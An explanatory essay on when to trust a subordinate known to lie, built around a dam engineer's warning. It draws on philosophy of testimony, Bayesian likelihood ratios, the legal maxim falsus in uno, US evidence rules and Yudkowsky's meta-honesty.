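# Trusting a Subordinate Who Is Known to Lie: Testimony, Character and Verification

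## The problem and how to weigh a report

Testimony, in philosophy, is a statement that a speaker asks a hearer to accept on the speaker's word. Examples include a witness's evidence in court and a stranger's directions. Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or distant countries comes from testimony. People who run large organisations rely on it even more, because they act mostly on what subordinates tell them and can check only a little of it. One question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, is when it is reasonable to rely on testimony. This is hard to answer when a superior has no time to check a report of a catastrophe and knows that the subordinate who made it sometimes lies.

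Suppose an engineer who looks after a dam tells the responsible minister that it will fail within a day. Thousands of people live in the valley below. Evacuating them would be expensive and would probably kill a few people in road accidents and hurried hospital transfers. No team can inspect the dam in time. The minister also knows that the engineer has lied about this dam several times, telling journalists who asked about faults that there were none.

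The probability that the dam will fail is a separate question from whether to evacuate, since even a fairly small chance of a flood might justify clearing the valley.

### Lies, mistakes and who heard the lie

If the dam is sound, the engineer's report that it isn't is either a lie or an honest mistake, perhaps caused by a blocked pipe that sent a pressure gauge off its scale. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), wrote that "insincerity and honest error are both perfectly possible", and that a hearer should therefore always assess a speaker for trustworthiness. The engineer's lies to the press are evidence about insincerity, but they leave the risk of honest error roughly unchanged.

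Sincerity and reliability go together less often than one might expect. Fred Dretske describes a wine connoisseur who can tell a Medoc from a Chianti without fail, but wrongly believes that both come from Bordeaux. The connoisseur tastes a Medoc and tells a novice that it is a Bordeaux. The statement is sincere and true, and on Dretske's account the connoisseur even knows it to be true. But the novice learns only that the wine is a Bordeaux or a Chianti, because the connoisseur would have said "Bordeaux" for either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's newer entry under the title *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* retells Jennifer Lackey's example of the opposite case, in which a creationist schoolteacher doesn't believe in human evolution but teaches it accurately from the textbook. Her pupils seem to learn something that she herself does not believe. So a speaker's belief in a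 report isn't enough to make it useful, and apparently isn't always necessary.

A person can also deceive without lying. Kant imagined someone who packs a suitcase in full view so that onlookers will wrongly conclude he is about to travel. An engineer could similarly mislead the minister by truthfully saying that the gauge has never read so high, but not mentioning the blocked pipe. For the minister's purposes, this is equivalent to a lie because it causes the same false alarm about a sound dam.

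Then there is the matter of whom the subordinate has lied to. Known lies fall roughly into three groups:

- Lies to an enemy, such as a false account of the dam's defences given to a saboteur.
- Lies to a third party on the superior's behalf, such as telling reporters that a crack is routine wear so as to spare the ministry a scandal.
- Lies to the superior, such as telling the minister that repairs are complete when they have not begun.

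The engineer's denials to the press look like lies on the ministry's behalf, and the minister may have asked for them. If the minister approved them, it would be odd to treat them later as proof that the engineer deceives ministers. That explanation deserves some suspicion, though, because hiding faults from reporters also protects the engineer's own reputation, and any claim to have done it for the ministry comes from a known liar. A past lie to the minister about the state of the dam would be a much stronger reason to doubt the present report than a lie to the press for either motive, because the speaker, listener and subject would all be the same. How far dishonesty carries over from one listener to another is an empirical question that can't be answered by sorting the lies.

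### What a hearer needs before believing

Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about what makes it reasonable to believe a speaker. Few doubt that people learn from one another. Gelfert (2018) observes in *Testimony* that the argument is mostly about how and when they do.

Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs independent grounds for thinking the speaker reliable. Hume traced all confidence in witnesses to "our observation of the veracity of human testimony", meaning that people trust reports because they have so often found them to match the facts. On this view, justification by testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference, hence the name. The grounds can't themselves rest on testimony, because the hearer would then be relying on one speaker's word to establish that another is reliable.

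A global reductionist wants evidence that people's statements are generally true, while a local reductionist wants evidence about this speaker on this occasion. The main problem with the global version, as Fricker argued, is that testimony is too varied to have one useful level of reliability. People are excellent sources on their own taste in music but often poor ones on politics. A local reductionist asks whether the speaker usually tells the truth about similar things in similar settings, which seems much closer to what the minister needs to find out.

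Anti-reductionists follow Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, and hold that every hearer is entitled by default to believe what they are told. Reid thought that nature gives people a tendency to speak the truth and a matching tendency to believe what they hear. Trust is strongest in small children, and experience later restrains it. Tyler Burge's modern version says that a person may accept what someone intelligibly presents as true unless there are stronger reasons not to. The best argument for this view is that reductionism requires evidence that hearers often can't have. A three-year-old has no record of her parents' reliability, and a traveller in a strange city knows nothing about the passer-by who points out the hotel, yet both seem reasonable in believing what they hear. Reductionists answer that a default right to believe would also entitle people to believe an anonymous blogger.

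The dispute between reductionists and anti-reductionists matters less to the minister than it first appears, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states both positions with the condition that the hearer have no undefeated defeaters. A defeater here is a reason to think the testimony false or unlikely to be true. It may be evidence against the claim itself, such as a clean inspection last week, or against the source, such as a record of lying. That record weakens the positive grounds that reductionists say the minister needs, and it calls into question the entitlement to believe testimony that anti-reductionists start from.

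An example about Burge's principle shows how little it takes to override the entitlement. A stranger gives driving directions in the same accent as another stranger whose directions turned out to be wrong. If the hearer may use no other knowledge of the world, the shared accent is enough to do this. The ordinary knowledge that accents have very little to do with honesty restores the entitlement. Several documented lies about the dam in question are a much stronger reason for doubt, and it will take more than general knowledge to outweigh them. Fricker's position poses a different problem in the engineer's case. She denies that hearers may assume a speaker's reliability but lets them assume sincerity by default, and the press record puts sincerity in doubt.

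The law of fraud makes a similar distinction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, a plaintiff suing over a fraudulent statement can show "justified reliance" without having had any particular reason to think the speaker honest, but not if the plaintiff had reasons to disbelieve the statement. A minister who knew about the press lies would probably have to explain why they relied on the subordinate's word.

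Much of the philosophical writing also concerns a very different sort of conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy centers its discussion on cases in which a stranger with no special expertise, no official duty to be accurate and little motive to deceive tells someone one ordinary fact. The dam example meets almost none of these conditions. The engineer is an expert with an official duty to report, and the minister knows a good deal about the engineer, some of it bad.

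The two camps still differ over what would justify trusting the engineer again. Suppose the minister discovers that the ministry's own press office wrote the denials and ordered the engineer to read them out. This is a reason to discount the original reason for doubt (a "defeater for the defeater"). If it is strong enough, an anti-reductionist can say that the minister may again trust the engineer by default. A reductionist will still want some positive evidence that the engineer reports faults accurately to the ministry. In practice the minister should want that evidence on either view, since the files presumably contain many of the engineer's past reports and it would be strange not to check them.

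Other philosophers, including Richard Moran, hold that telling someone something is a kind of guarantee, and that this guarantee, not evidence about the speaker, gives the hearer the right to believe it. A guarantee is not much use from someone who has given false ones. But Moran also points out that a hearer can take a speaker for a con man and still conclude that what he said is true. The minister can similarly treat the report like a gauge reading, as an event that is more likely if the dam is failing than if it is sound.

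### Bayes' rule for a report

How much more likely is the question that probability theory can help with. Let F stand for "the dam will fail within a day" and R for "the engineer reports that it will". Bayes' rule gives the probability of F once the minister has heard R:

P(F given R) = P(R given F) × P(F) / [P(R given F) × P(F) + P(R given not-F) × P(not-F)]

Bayes' rule uses three numbers here. P(F) is the prior probability of a failure, before anyone has reported one. P(R given F) is the chance that the engineer reports a failure when one is coming. P(R given not-F) is the false-alarm rate, the chance that the engineer reports a failure when none is coming. Alvin Goldman applied the rule to testimony in this form, building on Richard Friedman's analysis of witnesses in court.

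Suppose that after a week of heavy rain the prior probability that the dam is about to fail is 1 in 1,000, and that the engineer would report a real failure with probability 0.9. These figures are invented, and an ordinary dam on an ordinary day is far safer. In a million days like this one, the dam is about to fail on 1,000, and the engineer says so on 900 of them. On the other 999,000 days the dam is sound, and the weight of the report depends on how often the engineer raises the alarm anyway.

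| False-alarm rate | True alarms per million days | False alarms per million days | Probability of failure, given the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 99,900 | about 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 900 | 9,990 | about 8.3% |
| 0.001 | 900 | 999 | about 47% |

The same engineer, dam and words can leave the minister nearly certain that the dam is safe or close to an even bet.

A quicker method uses the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the report if the dam is failing divided by the chance of the report if it isn't. The ratio is 9, 90 and 900 in the three rows. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives the odds after the report. The prior odds of failure are 1 to 999, so a ratio of 90 turns them into 90 to 999, a probability of about 8.3%. A ratio of 1 changes nothing. Dretske's connoisseur has a ratio of 1 between Medoc and Chianti, and so would an engineer who announced a collapse before every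 budget meeting whatever the state of the dam. A lower prior reduces every figure in the table, so the more improbable the catastrophe, the rarer false alarms have to be before the report is very convincing.

The formula has no term for how often the speaker lies in general. Suppose one engineer misleads journalists every week but raises a false alarm with the ministry on only one sound day in a thousand. A colleague has never told a lie but frightens easily, and reports imminent collapse on one sound day in ten. If both would catch a real failure nine times in ten, the minister should give the liar's report about a 47% chance of being true and the honest colleague's about 0.9%. General dishonesty matters only as evidence about the false-alarm rate for this kind of report to this listener (or about the chance of hearing of a real failure). That evidence may be good or poor, and anyone who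 relies on it has to show the connection.

The false-alarm rate includes both lies and mistakes. It is the chance that the engineer invents a failure plus the chance that the engineer honestly sees one that isn't there. A minister who worries only about honesty may therefore neglect the larger source of false alarms. In the middle row, the total rate is 0.01. If mistakes account for 0.009 of that and lies for 0.001, making the engineer perfectly honest would raise the probability of failure only from 8.3% to 9.1%. If the proportions are reversed, it would raise the probability to 47%.

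The engineer's known lies were denials. A habit of hiding faults, if it extended to the minister, would first lower the chance that the minister hears about a real failure. If that chance falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and the false-alarm rate stays at 0.01, the probability that a report is true drops from 8.3% to 4.3%. That drop is substantial, but a tenfold change in the false-alarm rate would change the probability far more. The habit does more to weaken the engineer's silence as evidence that nothing is wrong. With the original figures, the chance of failure on a day without a warning is about 1 in 10,000, and with the concealing engineer it is about 1 in 1,800.

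All this depends on numbers that the minister has to estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies how people are to estimate the likelihoods and arrive at the priors as the key question for Bayesian accounts of testimony. Goldman and Shaked proved that, under certain conditions, updating on testimony in this way brings a hearer's degree of belief closer to the truth on average. One condition is that there is an objective likelihood of the witness's saying such a thing, and a minister who estimates that likelihood badly can't rely on the result.

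Low false-alarm rates are especially hard to establish. If the engineer has reported every day for a year without a single false alarm, that record is still compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a rate as high as 0.8%. At that rate the report supports a probability of only about 10%. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take roughly eight years of daily reports without a false alarm. Even then, the past days have to resemble today in the ways that matter. On most of them the engineer presumably had nothing to gain from raising an alarm. If the ministry decides tomorrow whether to close the engineer's department, those years are weak evidence about today's report. Someone has to judge which past occasions are similar enough to count before the rule can be applied.

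### A fictional case: the Keeper's request

Eliezer Yudkowsky's fiction about an invented world called dath ilan contains a purer version of the minister's problem. An order called the Keepers has, as part of its job, to think about ideas that are dangerous to spread. The highest Keeper first meets the nine chief legislators in secret, then appears with them before a closed emergency assembly of 324 representatives. She tells the assembly that the universe is more dangerous than anyone had hoped. She says civilization must slow or halt several major technologies and accept far more electronic surveillance than anyone had considered. She also says that about a fifth of the world's ablest people, now and in future, should pretend to burn out or retire and then work in secret on a new project. She could in principle explain why, but she says that doing so before there are mechanisms to stop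 the information spreading would add noticeably to the danger.

The representatives are worse off than the minister in one respect, because the engineer can describe cracks and readings, whereas the Keeper withholds her grounds altogether. A Keeper who had no grounds and wanted the surveillance for its own sake would be expected to do the same, so her secrecy does little to show whether the danger is real. Her plan would also have the representatives join in a large lie to the public, which shows them that she is willing to deceive nearly everyone for what she takes to be their good. They have to estimate how often a Keeper would bring such a warning to this assembly if there were no such danger.

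In the story, the highest Keeper then kills herself in a way that rules out revival, an enormous sacrifice in a world that preserves almost all of its dead in the hope of bringing them back. According to the narration, a sensible assembly should ignore such an act, because rewarding it would teach future leaders that they can get a proposal through by dying. The representatives adopt the plan anyway, perhaps because they had long thought Keepers exceptionally sane, so a real danger seemed to them a likelier explanation of her death than madness. A later character, who grew up with the results, notices that when Keepers oppose something without explaining why, people mostly drop it, and concedes that a corrupt order of Keepers could be steering Civilization that way.

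## The view that one known lie discredits the rest

After catching the engineer in several lies about the dam, the minister might decide to give no weight to anything else the engineer says about it. In Bayesian terms, the minister would assign the engineer's report a likelihood ratio of 1. There is a serious argument for doing this, though it may sound like resentment, and the argument begins with lies that most people would excuse.

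### The assurance an enemy would also give

Suppose the engineer has lied only to people who wish the ministry harm. The engineer explains this, and adds that the minister is a friend and will always hear the truth. The argument against accepting the explanation goes like this:

1. Lies tend to come out, because listeners often know something that contradicts them. What the listeners then learn about the speaker may matter more to them than the subject of the lie.
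2. The speaker's friends hear about the lie too, and have to ask whether the speaker might also be lying to them.
3. The speaker can tell them that only enemies get lies and that they are friends. But a speaker who secretly regarded them as enemies would tell them the same thing.
4. The assurance therefore doesn't help them work out which they are, and they have to discount whatever else the speaker tells them.
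5. Other boundaries have the same problem. Someone known to lie when money is at stake has to convince listeners that there is no money behind today's report.

If a speaker loses enough credibility, nobody believes the speaker about anything, so the speaker can no longer inform or even deceive anyone. The distrust may also spread to similar people, since a minister who has had one dishonest dam engineer may start to doubt other dam engineers.

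The reasoning about the assurance is correct, because a friendly engineer and a hostile one would both profess loyalty, which gives the assurance a likelihood ratio of about 1. Even a slight suspicion of hostility can also greatly weaken a report as evidence. Suppose a friendly engineer raises a false alarm on one sound day in a thousand. A hostile one, who wants to embarrass the minister with a pointless evacuation, does so on half of all sound days after heavy rain. Both would report a real failure nine times in ten, and the prior probability of failure is still 1 in 1,000. The minister doesn't know which kind of engineer is speaking, so the false-alarm rate is an average of the two, weighted by the chance of each.

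| Chance that the engineer is hostile | False-alarm rate | Probability of failure, given the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | about 47% |
| 1% | 0.6% | about 13% |
| 10% | 5.1% | about 1.7% |

But the minister may be able to learn whose side the engineer is on without relying on the engineer's word. Suppose the ministry's files show that the engineer once admitted an expensive mistake that nobody else would have noticed, and lost a promotion over it. If a friendly engineer is 20 times as likely as a hostile one to have done this, a 10% suspicion of hostility falls to about 0.6%. The probability of failure, given the report, then rises from 1.7% to about 19%. The figure is 20 and not 2,000 because a patient enemy might accept a lost promotion to make one big lie succeed later. Still, the argument about assurances gives no reason to ignore such evidence.

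The argument also works better for some boundaries than for others. Friendship is hard to see from outside, but people can easily tell whether a poker player who bluffs is in a game. The minister similarly knows that they are not a journalist, and would have little to fear if the engineer's practice were only to mislead the press. But the denials fit other practices just as well, such as lying to anyone who could get the engineer into trouble. Advocates of meta-honesty, which means being strictly honest about when one would lie, think that a speaker can make such limits credible.

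Some people who hold the strict view add an argument about knowledge. If someone believes a small lie on Monday and a true statement on Tuesday, both times because they think the speaker is honest, their belief in the true statement arguably isn't knowledge, because it rests on a false premise. That seems plausible for a person who hasn't found out about the lie. But the minister has found out, so they don't assume that the engineer is honest in general. They need only the much narrower premise that the engineer rarely invents failures when reporting to the ministry, which could be true of a habitual liar.

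### What liars leave out of the count

The philosopher Sissela Bok argued in *Lying* (1978) that liars are bad judges of the harm they do. They usually weigh the immediate good and harm of a particular lie from their own point of view, in which their motives look better than they would to the person deceived. They tend to overlook harm that builds up slowly and is hard to undo, both to their own habits and to general trust. People who discover that someone has lied to them about something important become wary of that person and reconsider what they had believed and done because of earlier statements. Bok also thought that liars rely on a trust that other people's honesty maintains.

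The engineer's denials fit this account quite well. When the engineer told reporters that the dam had no faults, he or she probably expected a few journalists to print something reassuring and the ministry to avoid a scandal. The engineer probably did not consider one day needing the minister to believe a warning about the same dam. Even a lie meant for an enemy can reach other people. In May 1960 American officials tried to mislead Moscow by claiming that a plane lost over the Soviet Union had been on a weather flight. American newspapers printed the story, and their readers learned that it was false when Nikita Khrushchev announced that he had the spy pilot alive.

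Bok was writing mainly for people deciding whether to lie, and she did not think that every lie is wrong. Her argument has less force for someone deciding how much to trust a liar's report. It gives good reason to expect that a liar will lose more trust than they foresaw, but it does not settle whether hearers are right to withdraw that much trust. A public that has learned to ignore dam engineers, for example, may be making a dangerous mistake.

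### False in one thing, false in everything

Courts have had to answer that question for centuries, because jurors often hear from a witness who has plainly lied about something. The traditional answer is the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, "false in one thing, false in everything". In its mandatory form, which English courts used in the seventeenth century, jurors had to treat all of that witness's testimony as unreliable. Justice Joseph Story took the same view in the US Supreme Court's *The Santissima Trinidad* (1822), writing that courts facing deliberate falsehood are "bound, upon principles of law and morality and justice" to apply the maxim (quoted in *Gillett v. Wimer*). He asked what ground for belief could remain once a party had shown so little regard for the difference between truth and falsehood.

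Thomas Starkie, an English writer on evidence whom *Campbell v. State* quotes, gave a more careful reason. Jurors believe a witness they have never met because experience has taught them that people generally tell the truth. A witness who lies on one point loses that presumption, which leaves the jurors no basis for believing the rest. Starkie's argument is close to Hume's account of testimony. Its weakness is that the jurors' experience is of ordinary people, nearly all of whom lie now and then. One lie may only show that the witness is like the people whose word the jurors have learned to trust. But fewer people lie under oath about something important than lie about liking a present, so perjury is much stronger evidence that a witness is unusual.

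Lord Ellenborough rejected the mandatory rule in England in 1809, reasoning that someone who has sworn falsely about one fact may still feel the obligation of an oath later. Many American courts eventually moved to a permissive form, in which jurors may disregard everything a lying witness says but don't have to. The North Carolina Supreme Court's *State v. Williams* (1855) left the maxim to the jury's judgement and denied that it allows a judge to take the evidence away from them. By the time of the Seventh Circuit's *Shecil v. United States* (1915), federal jurors no longer had to reject all of a wilful liar's testimony. The model instruction in New Jersey Courts' *False in One* lets jurors believe some of such testimony or none of it.

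Judges also narrowed the rule. In an Oregon case from the early twentieth century, a trial judge told jurors to distrust a witness who was "false" in one part of his testimony, and said that a mistaken witness counted as false. Justice Slater ordered a new trial because of the remark about mistakes. He relied on John Henry Wigmore, the leading American authority on evidence, who had explained the reasoning behind the maxim: a person may misremember one thing and be accurate about others, but someone who deliberately misstates a fact is supposedly "equally likely to do the same thing repeatedly". In many states the lie also had to concern a material point, one that mattered to the case. The Illinois Supreme Court added in 1871 that jurors could reject a wilful liar's evidence "if not corroborated". Under that version, the minister would have to look for corroboration before setting the warning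 aside. A second gauge that also read high would be enough reason to keep considering the engineer's report.

Wigmore explained the maxim but called it "in itself worthless" in a passage that *Turner v. State* quotes. He thought one version contains a little truth that nobody needs to be told, and the others are simply false about life. He considered the maxim useless to jurors because it only permits what they may do anyway, and harmful in practice because people misunderstood it and lawyers used it to get new trials over trivial points. Judge Richard Posner was equally dismissive in *Kadia v. Gonzales* (2007), an immigration case, calling it a "discredited doctrine" based on "primitive psychology". But he was mainly concerned with witnesses who fumble and exaggerate, and he distinguished their innocent mistakes from slips which show that the witness is a liar.

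The maxim survives in some courts. In *Li v. Holder* (2013), a federal appeals court allowed immigration judges to use material inconsistencies in one part of an asylum seeker's case as grounds for disbelieving another part. At O. J. Simpson's murder trial in 1995, Judge Lance Ito told jurors to distrust a witness who had wilfully lied about one material matter. The instruction most obviously applied to Mark Fuhrman, a detective who had testified to finding a bloody glove at Simpson's home. Fuhrman had also denied under oath that he had used a racist slur in the past ten years, and tape recordings proved that he had. This lie was especially damaging because it concealed a possible motive for framing a black defendant. A lie about his age would have shown the same willingness to lie under oath, but it would have given the jury much less reason to doubt his account of finding the glove.

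If the maxim applied to every kind of lie, it would discard nearly all human testimony, because nearly everyone has lied about something. Its defenders could limit it to people who have been caught, but then the engineer's report would become worthless while that of a colleague who lies just as often, but more skilfully, kept its full value. They could limit it further, to deliberate lies about important matters, as the courts did. Each restriction makes the maxim more reasonable, but also closer to an ordinary judgement about whether the known lie resembles the one the hearer is worried about.

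A superior might still want the strict rule as a threat. If a ministry announced that it would ignore anyone caught lying, its engineers would have a strong reason not to lie. But carrying out the threat is harder to justify when ignoring a true warning would harm the people in the valley.

### Character for truthfulness in American courts

For most purposes, the US *Federal Rules of Evidence* bar lawyers from using a person's past to argue how they behaved on a particular occasion. Under Rule 404, which Open Casebook reprints, a prosecutor may not argue that a defendant probably robbed a bank because he has robbed banks before. Hornstein (1997), in *Between Rock and a Hard Place*, gives the usual reasons for such limits: the evidence would prejudice jurors against the defendant, take up time and confuse the issues.

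Rule 404 makes an exception for witnesses. Lawyers may attack a witness's character for truthfulness under Rules 608 and 609. Under Rule 608 a lawyer can call someone to say that the witness has a reputation for lying or is, in their opinion, untruthful. Lawyers can offer evidence of honest character only after such an attack, according to the text in the Eleventh Circuit's *Annotations and Comments*. The judge may also let the lawyer ask the witness about particular past acts that bear on truthfulness. If the engineer were testifying about the dam, a lawyer could ask about the press denials. But if the engineer said they had never happened, the lawyer couldn't play the recordings merely to prove a dishonest character.

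Under Rule 609, judges weigh the value of most felony convictions against the prejudice they may cause, but must admit a conviction if proving the crime required proving a dishonest act or false statement. Schupack (2021) points out that no other federal rule of evidence takes away a judge's discretion to exclude evidence as more prejudicial than useful. Jurors may still believe the witness, so even this provision is milder than the old mandatory maxim. Some states took the opposite approach, and Hornstein cites a Montana rule that bars the use of convictions to attack any witness's credibility.

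Lawyers disagree about whether such a record helps to identify a lying witness. Teaching material from Indiana University treats the value of dishonesty convictions as clear. Stetson University (2023) objects in a lesson on the same rules that there is no proof that general character predicts who will lie under oath. The law professor H. Richard Uviller, whom Hornstein quotes, suggested that the rules may have reversed common sense. He thought it more reasonable to infer that a thief has stolen again than that a thief is lying on the witness stand.

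A defendant's criminal record affects juries. Hornstein cites Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966), in which the chance of acquittal in an otherwise evenly balanced case fell from 65% to 38% when the jury knew about the defendant's earlier convictions. Some of those jurors may have concluded that the defendant was lying, while others may have inferred directly from the earlier convictions that the defendant had probably committed this crime too, which is the inference that Rule 404 forbids.

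The courts' reasons for excluding character evidence only partly apply to the minister. Cardiff University's *Legal Character Evidence Prohibitions and the Opacity of Character* defends the exclusion partly because people overestimate the value of such evidence, and ministers can make that mistake too. But it also relies on the law's preference for avoiding false convictions, even if more guilty people go free. In the dam case, ignoring a true warning is probably the worse mistake.

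Rule 404 also permits lawyers to use past acts for purposes other than proving character, such as showing what someone knew. If the engineer lied when they told reporters that the dam had no faults, then the dam had faults and the engineer knew about them. Discovering the lie therefore raises the prior probability that the dam will fail, as well as making the engineer less trustworthy. A minister who considers only the engineer's character will miss this evidence about the dam.

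### Friedman's three probabilities

Richard Friedman, whose analysis of witnesses Goldman later built on, used Bayes' rule in a 1991 law review article to ask when a bad character should count against a witness. His proposal was to stop lawyers from attacking the character of criminal defendants who testify, while still allowing some attacks on other witnesses. Uviller (1994), in *Unconvinced, Unreconstructed, and Unrepentant*, quotes the three probabilities on which the argument rests:

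- the probability that the defendant is innocent, leaving aside the defendant's own testimony;
- the probability that the defendant would give this testimony if innocent;
- the probability that the defendant would give this testimony if guilty.

These correspond to the minister's prior probability, the chance that the engineer reports a real failure, and the false-alarm rate. On Friedman's account, evidence of a dishonest character could matter mainly by raising the probability that a guilty defendant would give this testimony. But that probability is already high, because almost anyone facing prison has a strong reason to claim innocence. An ordinary witness with nothing at stake usually has much less reason to lie, so a dishonest character can make more difference.

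Invented figures can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose an innocent defendant would deny the crime on the stand with probability 0.95, a guilty one with a clean record with probability 0.90, and a guilty one with a fraud conviction with probability 0.95. The conviction reduces the likelihood ratio of the denial from about 1.06 to 1, so the jury loses almost nothing by learning that it can't trust the defendant. Now suppose a bystander says that two men fled in a blue car. If they did, the bystander would say so with probability 0.8. If they didn't, an honest bystander would say so with probability 0.01 and a convicted fraudster with probability 0.05. The conviction reduces the ratio from 80 to 16, which could easily decide a case.

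Uviller objected that the formula begins by assuming that the defendant is guilty, or innocent, when the jury's job is to find out which. This objection seems weak, because Bayes' rule requires the jury to consider both possibilities without assuming that either is true. His stronger objection was that the formula doesn't help the jury estimate how likely a particular witness is to lie. He also argued that a bad record, if it showed anything, would suggest that the defendant is in fact guilty and therefore lying, not that a guilty defendant is more likely to lie. In Friedman's scheme that would mean changing the first probability, which is supposed to be set without considering the defendant's credibility.

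Uviller also doubted that character matters much for other witnesses. He thought that if a man with a five-year-old conviction for car theft testifies that he saw two men run out of a saloon after a shooting, the conviction is very little help in judging whether he is lying. He argued that whether people lie on the stand depends mainly on how much they have to gain and whether they think the lie will work. Next to these, past crimes are "like a candle in a halogen beam". He therefore wanted judges to have the same discretion over attacks on prosecution witnesses as over attacks on defendants. One of his examples was a person who accuses the police of brutality and has an earlier conviction for resisting arrest.

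How much the engineer's record matters depends on what they would gain from a false alarm. If the ministry is about to close their department and an emergency would save it, the engineer resembles Friedman's defendant, and even a spotless record would do little to make their warning convincing. If they have nothing to gain, they are more like the bystander, and their lies to the press could matter a good deal. That depends on how far dishonesty carries over from one audience to another. Uviller judged this from his own reading of human nature, but psychologists have tested it in experiments.

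## The view that a liar with known limits can be believed

People often trust someone for one purpose and not for another. A patient may trust a surgeon completely in the operating theatre and still refuse to lend the surgeon money. Similarly, if the minister knows that the engineer deceives journalists and saboteurs but never the ministry, the lies to outsiders needn't reduce the value of a warning. But it is hard to find out where the limits are and whether today's report falls inside them.

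### Trusting someone about something

Many philosophers hold that trust is a three-part relation, in which A trusts B about X or to do X. On this view, "the minister trusts the engineer" leaves out X, much as "Leeds is nearer" leaves out what Leeds is nearer to.

The political theorist Russell Hardin included the third place in his definition of trust. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes the definition from his *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002). Hardin held that people trust someone who they think has a selfish reason to look after their interests "in the relevant matter", because that person wants to keep the relationship going. He called this encapsulated interest. The engineer may care a great deal about a relationship with the ministry and not at all about one with a reporter. If so, a lie to the reporter shows little about how the engineer treats the ministry.

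The third place, X, has to be narrower than a topic, though. The press denials and the warning are both about the condition of the dam, so a minister who asks whether to trust the engineer "about the dam" will find a bad record. The view needs X to be something like "reports to the ministry about the dam". In *Unreliable Testimony*, Fricker shows how much such choices matter with the example of a mechanic who tells his customer only truths about her car but is wildly wrong about driving directions. The customer would believe him about either. Her way of forming beliefs is reliable if one counts only beliefs about the car, but unreliable if one counts everything he might tell her. Fricker prefers the broader count. The narrower one seems more useful to the minister, who has a single report to judge, but it can become so narrow that it includes no past reports, as it would if X were "reports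 to this minister of imminent collapse after a wet week in March".

Some people go further and argue that a lie to the right person makes the liar more trustworthy. In an online discussion of lying to Nazi soldiers about a hidden family, one participant reasoned that an opponent of the Nazis who witnessed the lie would learn which side the liar was on. Another said that such a lie should not worry a friend if the two know each other's goals, their goals agree, and the liar doesn't lie for no reason. The minister and the engineer both want to avoid a flood, but they may disagree about budgets, blame and the future of the engineer's department. The press denials also served the engineer's reputation, so they are poor evidence of loyalty.

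### Meta-honesty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the story about the Keepers, has proposed a way for speakers to tell others where their limits are. *Meta-Honesty* (2018) begins with a rule he had long tried to follow, that he should never say anything literally false. He came to think the rule was a poor foundation. It favours people quick enough with words to reply "Getting along" when "Fine" would be untrue. He would also lie to the Gestapo about Jews in his attic, and he thinks even extremely honest people would agree with him.

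His replacement has two parts:

1. Be at least as honest as an unusually honest person.
2. When someone asks under this code when you would lie or mislead, give a frank and accurate picture, and never lie in that answer.

He insists that the second part doesn't excuse lies the first part forbids. Speakers should be willing to defend each kind of exception in public, even to someone who has never heard of the code.

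Refusing to answer, which Yudkowsky calls Glomarization, is a workable alternative to lying on only a few subjects. A navy can always decline to say which submarines carry nuclear weapons, so a refusal reveals nothing. Suppose, though, that someone spent last night hiding a fugitive marijuana seller, and a friend asks what they did. Refusing to answer only about that night would reveal that they had something to hide. To avoid this, they would also have to refuse after every ordinary evening, and on every other subject they might one day want to hide something about. They could then answer hardly any questions. The police, who wouldn't know about the policy, would also find the refusal suspicious.

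By this standard the engineer's denials are hard to defend. The ministry could have adopted a policy of never discussing inspections with reporters, so the engineer probably had no need to lie, and lying without need would break the first part of the code. Some readers of the post pointed out, however, that a person could break the first part by lying fairly often and still keep the second by being completely accurate about when they lie. The minister mainly needs the second part.

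Someone who knows when a speaker would lie can draw definite but limited conclusions from what the speaker says. In Yudkowsky's example, a friend asks what he did last night, and he replies that he stayed at home. The friend can rule out a trip to the cinema, because Yudkowsky wouldn't lie about that, and a secret date, because he would have declined to answer. But the friend can't tell from the answer whether Yudkowsky was at home or hiding a fugitive, since he would have said the same thing in both cases. Suppose the friend had put the chances at 90% for staying home, 9% for the cinema or a date, and 1% for the fugitive. After the answer, they are about 98.9%, zero and 1.1%, so the odds between home and the fugitive are still 90 to 1.

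Yudkowsky admits that this is still deception, because even a friend who has discussed the code at length won't remember every exception each time. The minister, too, would need to remember the engineer's exceptions while deciding whether to evacuate a valley.

The ban on lying about the exceptions is absolute, and Yudkowsky uses a dialogue between Harry Potter and Dumbledore to explain why. Dumbledore asks whether Harry might lie about when he would lie if he thought they had become enemies. Harry says no, because Dumbledore would then always have to worry that Harry secretly regarded him as an enemy, and could never rely on his answers even if they were friends. This answers the argument that a friend and an enemy would give the same assurance. A hostile engineer who keeps the code would either answer differently from a friendly one or decline to answer. The minister then has to judge whether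 the engineer keeps the code, which may be easier than judging whether the engineer is secretly hostile.

An enemy could use the absolute ban to extract secrets, so Yudkowsky says that people must not ask about exceptions to find out particular facts. If they do, the speaker may refuse to answer, and should sometimes refuse even with nothing to hide. The minister therefore has to ask before anyone needs the answer. "When would you tell a minister that a dam was failing if it wasn't?" is a proper question in a quiet month, but during an emergency it would look much more like an interrogation, and an honest engineer might be entitled to decline.

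### Reliable statements from an insincere speaker

A meta-honest liar is useful because they are sincere about something. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has argued that a speaker's statements can be reliable even without sincerity. *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (Graham and Bachman, 2019) reprints her example of a consistent liar. Bertha has a brain lesion that makes her lie about the wild animals she sees. A surgeon can't repair it, so he makes a second lesion that causes her to misperceive animals in a matching way. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse and lies that it was a deer. Nearly everything she says about animals is now insincere but true. Henry, who knows none of this, believes her when she says there is a deer nearby, and Lackey thinks he comes to know that there is.

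A more ordinary case could arise at the dam. Suppose the engineer doesn't know that the water gauge reads a metre too low, and always adds a metre to the reading to frighten the ministry into paying for repairs. Every level the engineer reports would then be correct, even though the engineer is lying each time.

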